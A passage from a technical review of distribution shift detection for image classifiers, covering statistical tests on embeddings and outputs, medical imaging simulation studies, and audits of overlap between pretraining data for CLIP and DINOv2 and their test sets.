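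They also prove that, for some prevalence shifts, BBSD becomes less sensitive as the classifier gets worse. Even with an excellent classifier, BBSD can't detect a shift that leaves the predictions unchanged, as may happen when a new scanner changes every image. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run BBSD alongside MMD on embeddings and apply Bonferroni to all the p-values together. A two-class model gives three p-values, so the cut-off is 1.67%, and the MMD test needs at least 60 shuffles to reach it. With 1,000 classes, it would need more than 20,000.

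### Shifts that the embeddings do not show

A test on embeddings can only compare distributions of the embeddings h(x), not of the images x. If two different image distributions produce the same distribution of embeddings, no such test can distinguish them, however many images it uses. For example, if an encoder gave every photograph the same embedding as its greyscale copy, no test on its embeddings could detect a camera fault that removed all colour.

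An RBF kernel on embeddings therefore keeps its guarantee for images only if the encoder never gives two different images the same embedding. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the dimensions maps many inputs to the same output, and that it is easy to construct shifts that disappear as a result. They speculate that such shifts are very rare unless someone designs them. Liu and colleagues cite a result that gives this some support. Projecting two different distributions onto one random direction almost surely preserves some difference between them, although detecting it may take a great many images.

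Self-supervised training, however, can make an encoder less sensitive to framing and colour. DINOv2, for example, learns to match different crops of the same image, and many methods also alter the colours. The embeddings may therefore hide real shifts, such as a change in how a technician positions patients or in a camera's white balance. The training objective alone does not show how large this effect is. Training rarely makes the embeddings of two crops identical, so a large enough batch may still reveal the shift.

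The factor q(x, y) in Liu and colleagues' kernel is a partial remedy. It compares the original inputs, so the kernel can in principle detect any difference between the image distributions. But a simple kernel on raw pixels works poorly in high dimensions, so detecting a shift that is visible only through q could require an impractically large batch.

### Images from the same patient or video

Shuffling labels is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, any image could equally well have been in the other group. Images from one patient or one video break this assumption because they resemble each other and always arrive together.

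Suppose two groups each contain images of five patients, with four nearly identical images per patient. The 40 images contain little more information than 10 would, one per patient. Shuffling them one by one usually puts images of each patient in both groups, so the shuffled groups look much more alike than two groups of different patients would. The observed difference then seems unusually large, and the test raises a false alarm.

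The solution is to keep all of a patient's images together when shuffling. Each exam in the mammography data used by Roschewitz and colleagues has four images, and they kept those four together when sampling and shuffling. With five patients per group, there are 126 possible splits, so the minimum p-value is 0.8%. Shuffling single images would allow about 69 billion splits and much smaller p-values, but ten patients can't provide that much evidence. With one reference video and one new video, keeping each video's frames together leaves only one split, so the p-value is always 1.

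The same precaution applies to the classifier test. If a patient's images are split between the training and held-out parts, the classifier can recognise the patient and score above 50% even when there is no shift.

### Testing every day

A monitoring system repeats its test on each new batch. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, note that the probability of no false alarm in w independent tests is (1 − α)ʷ. For 30 tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

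1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

A hospital that tests daily should therefore expect a false alarm in most months. A Bonferroni correction could lower the cut-off to 0.05/30, or 0.17%, but monitoring usually has no planned end, so there is no fixed number of tests to divide by. Many systems also test overlapping windows of recent data, so the results are not independent.

Sequential tests are designed for this situation. Ackerman and colleagues measured the distance between the average embedding of each batch of 16 images and the average of the training images, which gave one number per batch. They then applied a change-point model to the growing series. At each step, the model runs a two-sample test on every division of the series into "before" and "after" and keeps the largest standardised difference. It signals a shift if this difference exceeds a threshold found by simulation. The thresholds change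 over time to keep the probability of a false alarm at each step at α, given no earlier alarm. The division with the largest difference also gives an estimate of when the shift began.

This guarantee controls the false-alarm rate at each step, but the probability of at least one false alarm still grows with the number of steps. If α is 5%, that probability reaches 78.5% within 30 steps. The rate is known even though every test reuses the same history, so the user can choose a suitable one. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a rate of one false alarm in 5,000 observations may be necessary before people trust the alarms, which would lower the probability within 30 steps to about 0.6%. But a stricter threshold also delays detection of real shifts. Reducing each batch to its average embedding loses information too, since a batch can become more varied without its average changing.

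### Significant shifts and harmful shifts

A small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ, but it does not measure how much the difference matters. With enough data, almost any trivial change becomes statistically significant. Suppose a classifier can tell old images from new ones with a true accuracy of only 51%. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the test has a power of about 9% with 200 held-out images and 88% with 20,000. The shift and its effect on a diagnosis are the same in both cases.

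Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions change constantly in practice, often without harm. The model's accuracy on the new images would show whether a shift is harmful, but those images have no labels. They suggest training a classifier to separate old images from new, then having someone label the images it most confidently calls new. If the original model gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This requires few labels and uses them where the data changed most. However, these are the least typical images in the batch, so the model's accuracy on them may be much lower than its accuracy overall.

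Labelling a random sample of new images directly tests whether a model has lost accuracy. Suppose the model had an error rate of 10% in validation, and the user labels 100 random new images. If the error rate has not changed, the probability of 16 or more errors is about 4%, so 16 errors would be significant at the 5% level. If the error rate has doubled to 20%, the test has about an 87% chance of detecting the change. A change of scanner that leaves the error rate at 10% would trigger the test only about 4% of the time.

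A test that uses labels can also detect a change in the relation between image and label, which no comparison of images can. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the model's accuracy may fall while the images stay the same. However, each check needs 100 expert labels, so a hospital might run an unlabelled test routinely and ask for labels only after an alarm. This saves work but would miss the new disease definition, because the images would never set off the alarm.

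## Simulated deployments of batch shift detectors

Researchers estimate a test's power to detect a new scanner or a different mix of patients by resampling real images. They can't calculate it from a formula because nobody knows those distributions exactly. They draw a reference group and a "new" group from a dataset, change the make-up of the new group, and count how often the test raises an alarm over many repetitions. They estimate the false-alarm rate from runs without the change.

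### Artificial changes to small pictures

Rabanser and colleagues made an early, broad comparison of batch shift detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added noise to the new images, rotated and zoomed them, altered them to fool a classifier, or removed some images of one class. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

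They ran the tests on raw pixels and on several summaries of each image, including 32 principal components, the output probabilities of a ResNet-18 classifier, and the codes from autoencoders, which are networks that compress and then reconstruct an image. The table gives detection rates averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| Test | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
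| KS tests on class probabilities (BBSD) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on principal components | 38% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

BBSD did best overall, even though its theory covers only prevalence shift. Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 1,000 pictures, BBSD detected the strongest rotations, displacements and zooms in 97% of runs and the removal of pictures from one class in 40%. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 pictures.

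This result does not show that outputs are better than embeddings in general. The outputs came from a trained ResNet-18, while the representations they were compared with came from simple projections and small autoencoders. No large pretrained encoder was tested. Many of the shifts also degraded the images enough to change the classifier's predictions. Later encoders made a fairer comparison possible, including on shifts that barely affect the classifier's task.

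### X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues made that comparison on medical images. Each dataset had a classifier to monitor and records they could use to change the mix of patients or equipment.

| Images | Classifier's task | Simulated covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Patient sex |
| PadChest chest X-rays, from Spain | Pneumonia | Patient sex, two scanners |
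| EMBED mammograms, from the US | Breast density, four grades | Six scanners |
| Retinal photographs from the US, India and France | Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes | Mix of the three source collections |

They also simulated prevalence shift on every dataset.

For the embeddings, they compared five ResNet-50 encoders:

- one with random weights
- one trained on ImageNet with labels
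- the encoder inside the monitored classifier
- one trained on ImageNet without labels
- one trained without labels on the same type of medical image

Both self-supervised encoders used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. The experiments on retinal photographs also used RetFound, a vision transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of retinal images.

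The reference group had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams. The new groups had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams for mammography. MMD was run on the first 32 principal components of the embeddings, and BBSD on the classifier's outputs. Each set-up was repeated 200 times, so the standard error of a detection rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. This standard error covers only the random sampling of images or exams, because every repetition used the same datasets and trained encoders.

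Tests on the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts in patient sex, no more than the expected rate of false alarms. MMD on self-supervised embeddings detected 85% on average with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. Encoders trained with labels were worse at detecting these shifts. Neither the supervised ImageNet encoder nor the monitored classifier's own encoder could detect a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA data, even with large groups of images.

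The results were similar for scanner changes on the mammograms. With 250 exams, the output tests detected 25% of the shifts, while every encoder except the random one detected at least 80%. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images, particularly on subtle shifts and small groups, so a hospital might be able to use a publicly available encoder. The study did not include DINOv2 or its successors, so it cannot show how much a newer general-purpose encoder would add.

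The ranking reversed under prevalence shift, with output tests doing best and embedding tests detecting less than half of the shifts on average. Roschewitz and colleagues gave figures for 1,000 PadChest chest X-rays in their reply to the paper's reviewers. The embeddings in this table come from the self-supervised ImageNet encoder.

| Shift in PadChest | Output tests | Embedding test |
|---|---|---|
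| Pneumonia, from 4% to 20% of films | 100% | 65% |
| Women, from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| One scanner's share, from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Mean | 60% | 88% |

The embedding test missed a third of the prevalence shifts and none of the scanner shifts, although the two changed the make-up of the group by similar amounts (16 and 17 percentage points). The size of the shifts therefore does not explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that pneumonia accounts for little of the variation between chest films, so it has little effect on the 32 components. The classifier's outputs, by contrast, are designed to separate films with pneumonia from films without it.

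The combined detector, called "Duo", runs both kinds of test and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. Its average detection rate on PadChest was close to 100%, and with 1,000 images it detected nearly every shift in the study more than 80% of the time. A reviewer objected that one of the separate tests beat it in several cases, and Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that Duo was best on average. The correction inevitably reduces sensitivity somewhat, but that loss is reasonable when the type of shift isn't known in advance.

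False alarms stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where the output tests and Duo gave somewhat more. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to chance differences between small samples in a task with uneven classes, but a valid p-value already accounts for such differences. A more likely cause is that a standard KS test treats the four related images of each exam as independent, whereas the team's MMD test kept them together.

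### Naming the type of shift

An alarm from the combined detector does not show what changed, so Roschewitz and colleagues added a second stage. It first estimates the class proportions in the new group from the classifier's outputs. For each class i, the quantity to estimate is

wᵢ = P_test(Y=i) / P_ref(Y=i)

The paper prints this ratio upside down where it defines it, but its later equations work only with the version given here. Let p(i|x) be the classifier's probability for class i on image x, and m the number of new images. The method looks for the values of w that bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible for all classes:

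P_ref(Y=i) ≈ (1/m) Σₓ [ p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x) ]

The denominator undoes the change in class proportions, so the average on the right should equal the old prevalence if the classifier's probabilities are accurate on the reference data and the distribution of images within each class has not changed.

In an invented example, 20% of reference films look suspicious, and half of those patients have pneumonia, while nobody else does. The prevalence is 10%, and the classifier gives every suspicious film a 50% probability of pneumonia. If the prevalence rises to 30%, about 38% of films will look suspicious, made up of the 30% with pneumonia and a ninth of the 70% without it. Averaging the classifier's probabilities would put the new prevalence at only 19%. Solving the equation gives w = 3 for pneumonia and w = 0.78 for no pneumonia, and therefore the correct prevalence of 3 × 10% = 30%.

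The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It resamples the labelled reference images to match the estimated proportions.
2. It compares the embeddings of the adjusted reference group with those of the new group. If they no longer differ significantly, it names the shift "prevalence".
3. If they still differ, covariate shift must be present, and the method compares the classifier's outputs.
4. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but not after it, the method names the shift "mixed". Otherwise it names it "covariate".

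With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts. With 500 images or 250 exams, it correctly identified an average of 89% of scanner or source changes. Mixed shifts were harder, and it identified 85% of them overall with 1,000 images. On PadChest, it identified 75% of the shifts that combined sex with prevalence and 77% of those that combined scanner with prevalence. On retinal photographs it identified 100%, but the covariate shift there changed the proportions of images from whole collections, one with high-quality images and others that included phone pictures. In the published 2025 version, Roschewitz and colleagues left out the RSNA data and corrected the definition of prevalence shift, so the averages differ slightly.

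A reviewer asked how the method could tell a change in prevalence from a classifier that performs poorly on new data. In the pneumonia example, if a new scanner made 38% of films look suspicious while the prevalence stayed at 10%, the outputs would be the same as before and the estimate would again be 30%. The method would probably detect the new scanner from the embeddings, but the outputs would match after the adjustment, so it would wrongly call the shift "mixed". Given the 89% average, this mistake cannot have been common in the simulated scanner changes, but other scanners may affect a classifier differently.

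The second stage also cannot output "no shift", so it assigns a type of shift to every false alarm. With a small group, the embedding test may miss a real covariate shift after the adjustment, and the method will classify it as "prevalence". Another reviewer pointed out that the paper does not test any corrections. The results therefore show that the method usually identifies the type of shift correctly, but not that acting on this information improves a diagnosis.

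### A retinal study that favoured trained classifiers

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) found MMD much less useful. The study used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients in California to compare BBSD, a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, and MMD with a learned kernel. Each set of new images came from a single subgroup of the original data, such as women, one ethnic group, patients with other eye diseases, or images of barely adequate quality.

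The table gives detection rates for the two trained methods, with 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each group. The column headings include the image width in pixels.

| Shift | Classifier, 512 | Classifier, 96 | Learned-kernel MMD, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 93% | 89% | 100% |
| Lower image quality | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| Women only | 4% | 7% | 18% |

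BBSD needed fewer images than MMD for some shifts. With 100 test images, it still detected every shift to patients with other eye diseases, while MMD detected 40%. Neither method detected the shift to women only or to Latin American patients, who already made up 69% of the data. The trained classifier detected both, although it needed 30,000 training images from each group to reach 79% on the shift to women only.

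The most important difference from the study by Roschewitz and colleagues is the encoder. Koch and colleagues' kernel had to learn its features from the two groups being compared, often from 1,000 images or fewer in each, whereas a frozen SimCLR encoder has already learned its features from a large dataset. Koch and colleagues did not test MMD on pretrained embeddings, so their poor results for MMD are evidence only about learned kernels.

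Image size explains less, since the classifier still detected 98% of the quality shifts at the kernel's resolution. The training objective may have contributed. Liu and colleagues, who found that learned kernels outperformed classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, maximised MMD² divided by its standard deviation. Koch and colleagues maximised MMD alone because dividing by the standard deviation had not helped in their earlier work. They suspect that classifiers did better because researchers know more about how to train them.

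The results on patient sex do not conflict. Human experts cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, whereas a chest X-ray shows anatomical differences. Koch and colleagues raised the share of women in their retinal data from 60% to 100%, and this shift was far harder to detect than the one from 44% to 25% in the RSNA data, even though it was larger. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test patient sex on retinal images.

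Neither study shows whether frozen embeddings beat a trained classifier, because neither tested both. A fair comparison would have to count the images used to train the classifier. Koch and colleagues' classifier detected every quality shift with 1,000 new images, half of them for training, which is close to the number used in the embedding tests. It needed 30,500 images to detect a shift in patient sex.

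The shift in patient sex was the hardest to detect, and it also affected the monitored model least. In both women and men, the model recognised 66% of the diabetic retinopathy cases that needed referral. Across ethnic groups, the figure ranged from 50% to 79%, although the lowest value comes from a group with only 261 test images.

### Small windows of aerial photographs

Aircraft and drones may need to detect a shift from far fewer images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on the RESISC45 collection and took the shifted images from two others, using only classes that the collections share. The shift to one of these, UCMerced, was harmful, as a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% on RESISC45 to 84.4%.

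The embeddings came from the same ResNet-18, which had started from ImageNet weights and then trained on the labelled aerial photographs, so the study provides no evidence about frozen self-supervised encoders. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér-von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions as the KS test does, had consistently high detection rates even in windows of 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, rarely detected the shift in small windows.

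Six single-image detectors on the same shift had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, with FPR@95 between 83% and 88%. This isn't a failure by the usual standard for single images, because the photographs show known classes. The figures are also consistent with successful detection on small windows. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to means 0.95 standard deviations apart. The mean of 16 independent scores has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations, so a one-sided test at the 5% level against a known reference mean would detect the shift about 98% of the time.

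The article's main text gives no false-alarm rate for unshifted windows. Almansour and Tonguz define the detection rate as the share of shifted windows that raise an alarm, so a test that always raised one would score 100%. A network can respond differently to images it was trained on, so if the reference group consisted of training images, even new photographs from RESISC45 might look shifted. Without a false-alarm rate, the high detection rates for Cramér-von Mises may reflect a more sensitive test or one that raises alarms more readily even without a shift.

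### Gradual and unlabelled change

In these simulations, the new group has the same mix of images from start to finish. Roschewitz and colleagues propose running their method on a rolling window, but they tested it on separate groups. Suppose a hospital takes 50 images a day, monitors the latest 1,000, and replaces its only scanner. After two days, 10% of the window comes from the new scanner, and replacing the whole window takes 20 days. Rabanser and colleagues found that BBSD with 1,000 images detected 54% of shifts when 10% of the images had changed and 84% when all of them had. They left correlated streams of images to future work.

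On a stream, the delay before an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time against its normal limits and are designed to minimize the delay at an acceptable rate of false alarms. None of the four simulation studies measures that delay. Almansour and Tonguz timed the computation but not how long a window takes to fill.

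The simulated false-alarm rates are also probably too low. An "unshifted" group is drawn at random from the same pool as the reference group, whereas in a real deployment staff, patients and workload change from week to week. Even supposedly random splits of a dataset can differ. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The shift did not harm the classifier, but it would have triggered an alarm in a monitoring system.

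Researchers can resample only by attributes that someone recorded, and usually only among kinds of image already in the dataset. A scanner that is new to the reference data may be easier to detect than these simulated shifts. Koch and colleagues needed only 150 images from each group to detect photographs too poor to interpret, which the reference data did not contain. Some real changes do not fit the simulations. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the examples of COVID-19 pneumonia, which was a new class, and vaccination, after which a model trained earlier would overestimate the risk of death. Roschewitz and colleagues' method for naming the type of shift has no category for either change.

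In a simulation, researchers can use the labels to check whether a shift harmed the classifier, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking the predicted risks, the model's confidence and the input images in the meantime, with regular checks on newly collected patient data. It also warns that a stable overall figure can hide a decline in one group of patients. Koch and colleagues recommend trying their tests on the records of a deployed product with known past shifts before using them in a live system.

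## Measuring overlap between pretraining data and test sets

Single-image and batch detectors both use frozen encoders pretrained on millions or billions of images. Many of those images came from the web, as do most test images. The overlap can range from an exact copy of a test image to a shared style, and a search for one degree of overlap can miss the others.

### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose the test image is the photograph of a Denison barb in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

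| Overlap | What the pretraining data contain | Usual search |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | The identical file | Exact hash |
| Near-copy | The same photograph, resized, cropped or recompressed | Perceptual hash or copy detector |
| Same class or source | Other photographs of Denison barbs, or other pictures from the same website | Class lists, captions, records of origin, nearest neighbours in embedding space |
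| Same style or distortion | Pictures of anything with the same look, such as the same kind of blur | Records of how the images were made, inspection by eye |

A hash turns a file into a short code. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash depends on the picture's coarse appearance, so it also matches many resized or recompressed copies. A copy detector is a network trained to give edited versions of one photograph similar embeddings and different photographs dissimilar ones, even when they show the same thing. A general-purpose encoder places all photographs of Denison barbs, a species of fish, close together, so nearest neighbours in its embedding space can indicate a shared class but do not prove copying.

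Overlap in style is the hardest to search for, because an encoder may rank images by content and largely ignore style. Testing a model on unusual images gives some idea of how it performs without any degree of overlap. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's 400 million pretraining images for near-copies of MNIST's handwritten digits and for images similar to them, and found almost none. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They conclude that CLIP does little to solve the problem of unfamiliar data and relies instead on a dataset so large that little is unfamiliar.

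### How the threshold changes the count

A nearest-neighbour search compares embeddings as a kNN detector does, but it looks for matches in the pretraining data. It flags a test image if the distance to the closest match is below a threshold τ. This distance is often 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Raising τ can add flagged images but cannot remove any.

A larger pretraining set also produces more accidental matches, so a threshold τ that works for one collection is unsafe for a larger one. If each unrelated image independently has a one in 10 million chance of falling within τ of a given test image, a search of 1.85 million images would flag about 17% of test images by accident, and a search of 142 million would flag nearly all of them.

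Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, audited benchmarks that ask a model questions about medical images by comparing the images with 1.85 million figures from medical articles. To set their distance threshold τ, they took 5,000 of these figures, measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the rest, and chose the value that only 1% of the distances fell below. They set a separate threshold for each of two versions of SigLIP, an image-text model.

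| Images searched for | Flagged by the smaller encoder (B-16) | Flagged by the larger encoder (SO400M) |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, medical benchmark | 19.8% | 4.2% |
| VQA-RAD, medical benchmark | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 paintings | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 ordinary photographs | 0% | 0% |

The choice of encoder changed SLAKE's count almost fivefold, although both thresholds came from the same 1% rule. The ratio between the benchmarks is more stable, with SLAKE's rate four to five times VQA-RAD's under either encoder. Xu and colleagues describe the gap as one to two orders of magnitude, but that is true only if SLAKE's rate under the smaller encoder is compared with VQA-RAD's under the larger one. The counts are also small. The 19.8% is 19 images and the 4.2% is four, which implies that the SLAKE test set has only about 96 distinct images.

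### Shared sources and copied items

Xu and colleagues then compared each of the 20 SLAKE images flagged by either encoder with its match. Every pair showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, such as a chest X-ray from the front. In 19 pairs, the anatomy, film markers or dates showed that the patients were different. The remaining pair might be a true duplicate. Some journal figures were the nearest neighbour of two different SLAKE images, which would be odd if each match were a copy. The matched images therefore probably came from similar sources, and at most one was a copy. Xu and colleagues made these judgements themselves and note that a radiologist has not confirmed them.

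The flagged images gave the models no clear advantage. For each of four models, Xu and colleagues compared the average log-probability of the correct answer's words on 247 questions about flagged images and 814 questions about the others. Two models did slightly worse on the flagged images and two did slightly better, including BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions. The comparison could miss a small benefit because it uses log-probability instead of accuracy and the two groups contain different questions. The audit also could not confirm that all four models had trained on the journal figures.

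When the pretraining data are closed, auditors can only look for traces of test data in a model's behaviour. One test used in the audit checks whether a model assigns a benchmark's answers higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders, as it might if it had trained on the published file. Another looks for answers that one model predicts much more easily than other models do. This second test flagged two models on SLAKE, but it flagged BLIP-2 at almost the same rate, and the 25 easiest examples were identical for all three. Xu and colleagues had first taken the agreement between the two models as evidence of shared training data, but withdrew that interpretation after adding BLIP-2. The order test also gave one misleading result, on a benchmark whose questions were grouped by source, but its result for one model on SLAKE held up under the checks. Both tests score text,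 so neither works on an encoder such as DINOv2, which outputs only embeddings.

### CLIP's audit

Researchers who have the pretraining data can go further. In 2021, Radford and colleagues used CLIP's pretraining data to audit its overlap with 35 test datasets. They ran a duplicate detector on each dataset, inspected the closest matches by eye, and chose a threshold for each dataset that kept false matches rare while catching as many copies as possible. The threshold divided the dataset into an "Overlap" part and a "Clean" part. They then measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the whole dataset and on each part.

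Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected overlap. Most of these were synthetic or specialised, and two, ObjectNet and Hateful Memes, contained images made after the pretraining data had been collected. Across all the datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. The main measure was the accuracy on the whole dataset minus the accuracy on the Clean part. It exceeded 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those differences were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The largest difference was 0.6 percentage points, on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs.

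These differences are small partly because the overlap is small. If o is the share of overlapping images and A stands for accuracy,

A_all − A_clean = o × (A_overlap − A_clean)

On Birdsnap, the overlap o was 12.1%, so a whole-dataset difference of 0.6 points means that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the others. With the median overlap of 2.2% and an accuracy of 60% on clean images, the difference could be at most 0.9 points, even if CLIP classified every overlapping image correctly. The audit is therefore good evidence that detected copies did not inflate CLIP's published accuracy by much, but weaker evidence that seeing a copy of an image makes no difference to the result on that image.

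The highest overlap, 21.5%, was on Country211, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken. Its images come from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items that also supplied part of CLIP's pretraining data. Including the overlapping images raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which implies that accuracy was about 0.9 points higher on those images than on the rest. Radford and colleagues suggest that the copies helped so little because the text beside them often did not mention the place. If so, a copy's effect on accuracy depends on what the encoder learned from it, and the result for CLIP may not hold for an encoder trained without text.

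"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" gives two reservations about its overlap analysis. First, it could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. Missed copies would remain in the Clean part and could hide some of the effect. Second, the Overlap and Clean parts may differ in difficulty or in their mix of classes, which can hide a benefit from copying or create the appearance of one. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the "overlaps" were black frames between scenes, which are impossible to classify, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on the Overlap part than on the Clean part. In CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many matches were false ones between small objects such as birds and planes.

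### A pilot study with cleaned test sets

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) calls CLIP's audit "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images follow the same distribution as the rest of the test set. Radford and colleagues had pointed out this problem but had not corrected for it. The pilot study started from a pattern in CLIP's accuracy. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the CLIP model built on a ResNet-50.

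| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-C (software corruptions) | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet (photographs repainted by software) | 20.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP did better on drawings and other renditions, which are common on the web, but worse on images altered by software. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data overlapped in style with the renditions but not with the altered images. The pattern fits that explanation, but CLIP also differs from the other network in its training task and amount of training data.

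To test for overlap directly, researchers removed test images that were too similar to any image in YFCC100M, which they used as a substitute for CLIP's unreleased pretraining data. They measured similarity with the image encoder of a larger CLIP model. After the removal, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. The researchers take this as evidence that overlap had improved CLIP's results on natural images. The text reports the direction of these changes but not their size.

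The rise on Stylized ImageNet is a reason for doubt. Having seen similar images should not make CLIP worse, so the removed images were probably harder than average, like the black video frames. Removal could also have changed the difficulty of ImageNetV2, where the removed images may have been ordinary, easy views. The study therefore has the same problem that it finds in CLIP's audit. It would help to test a network trained only on ImageNet on the same reduced test sets, because a similar drop in its accuracy would suggest that the cause was difficulty rather than overlap.

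The search also mixed different degrees of overlap. CLIP's encoder places different photographs of the same thing close together, so a match may share only its subject with the test image. YFCC100M is an imperfect substitute for CLIP's pretraining data, which included only a filtered part of it. Radford and colleagues report that requiring English titles or descriptions cuts the collection to about 15 million photographs. If the search covered all 100 million, most of the images it compared were not in CLIP's pretraining data.

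Wang and colleagues also searched Google Images for pictures from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical ones. This shows that copies are on the web, but not that they were in CLIP's pretraining data. The study gives good reason to look beyond exact copies but does not establish how much overlap raised CLIP's scores.

### The web images behind DINOv2 and DINOv3

CLIP's overlap with its test sets was mostly a by-product of collecting widely. The overlap of class in DINOv2's pretraining set, LVD-142M, follows from its design. Oquab and colleagues wanted web images that resembled established research datasets, which they used as seeds:

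1. They collected images from a public archive of web pages, removed unsafe pictures and those with matching hashes, and blurred faces. This left 1.2 billion unique images.
2. They ran a copy detector on this pool and removed near-duplicates. They also removed near-copies of images in the test or validation set of any benchmark they planned to use.
3. They computed an embedding of every remaining image with an encoder that had been pretrained, without labels, on ImageNet-22k.
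4. For each image in a large seed dataset, they retrieved its nearest neighbours in the pool, typically four. For small seed datasets, they grouped the pool into clusters and drew images from the cluster that matched each seed image.

DINOv2's pretraining set has 142 million images. The paper's main text lists the seed datasets as ImageNet-22k, the training images of ImageNet-1k, Google Landmarks, and "several fine-grained datasets", and an appendix gives the full selection. Anyone using DINOv2 with a particular OOD set should check both that appendix and the test set's own sources.

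ImageNet-22k is another name for ImageNet-21k, which supplied the outliers in SSB Hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. Those outliers are new to a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, but the pipeline was built to find more images like them. At four neighbours per image, a class with 500 images in ImageNet-22k could add up to 2,000 web images, though some seed images will share neighbours. Radford and colleagues put ImageNet at roughly 15 million photographs, so ImageNet-22k alone could account for up to 60 million of the 142 million images. Both figures are upper limits calculated for this report, not published counts.

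Removing near-copies of test images still leaves similar images in the pretraining data. If the copy detector deletes every web version of a test photograph of a microwave, the search will still retrieve photographs of other microwaves, including some of the same model in the same style. Oquab and colleagues had no reason to delete these, because they aimed to learn general features and measure accuracy on unseen images.

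Even exact copies of test images may remain for some OOD sets. Oquab and colleagues describe applying the removal step to the web pool but not the seed datasets, and only for their own benchmarks. In a diagram of the pipeline, they describe the retrieved images as adding to the seed datasets, which suggests that LVD-142M includes the seed images. If so, it could contain identical copies of test images taken from ImageNet-21k. Someone with access to both collections could check this with a hash search.

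Published results compiled in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) suggest how much resemblance to research datasets may matter. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of hard photographs, was 75.9% when the largest DINOv2 architecture was pretrained with LVD-142M, 73.5% with ImageNet-22k alone and 59.4% with uncurated images. The gap of 14 points or more is much larger than any effect attributed to copies in CLIP's audit. But curated images may also be clearer and more varied, and the training runs may differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to overlap of class or source.

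Rozumnyi and colleagues give LVD-1689M as the pretraining set for DINOv3. If the name follows the same pattern as LVD-142M, the set has about 1.7 billion images, almost 12 times as many. We can't tell from the name which seeds were used or which test images were removed, so the account of LVD-142M may not apply. The larger size alone makes the set more likely to contain any given kind of object.

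### Old photographs and new styles

Reducing one kind of bias in an OOD test can increase another. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided most style cues by taking their outliers from ImageNet's own validation images. Those images have been public for well over a decade, so any later web crawl could have picked up copies. Any exact match that the annotators found through reverse image search showed that a copy was on the web.

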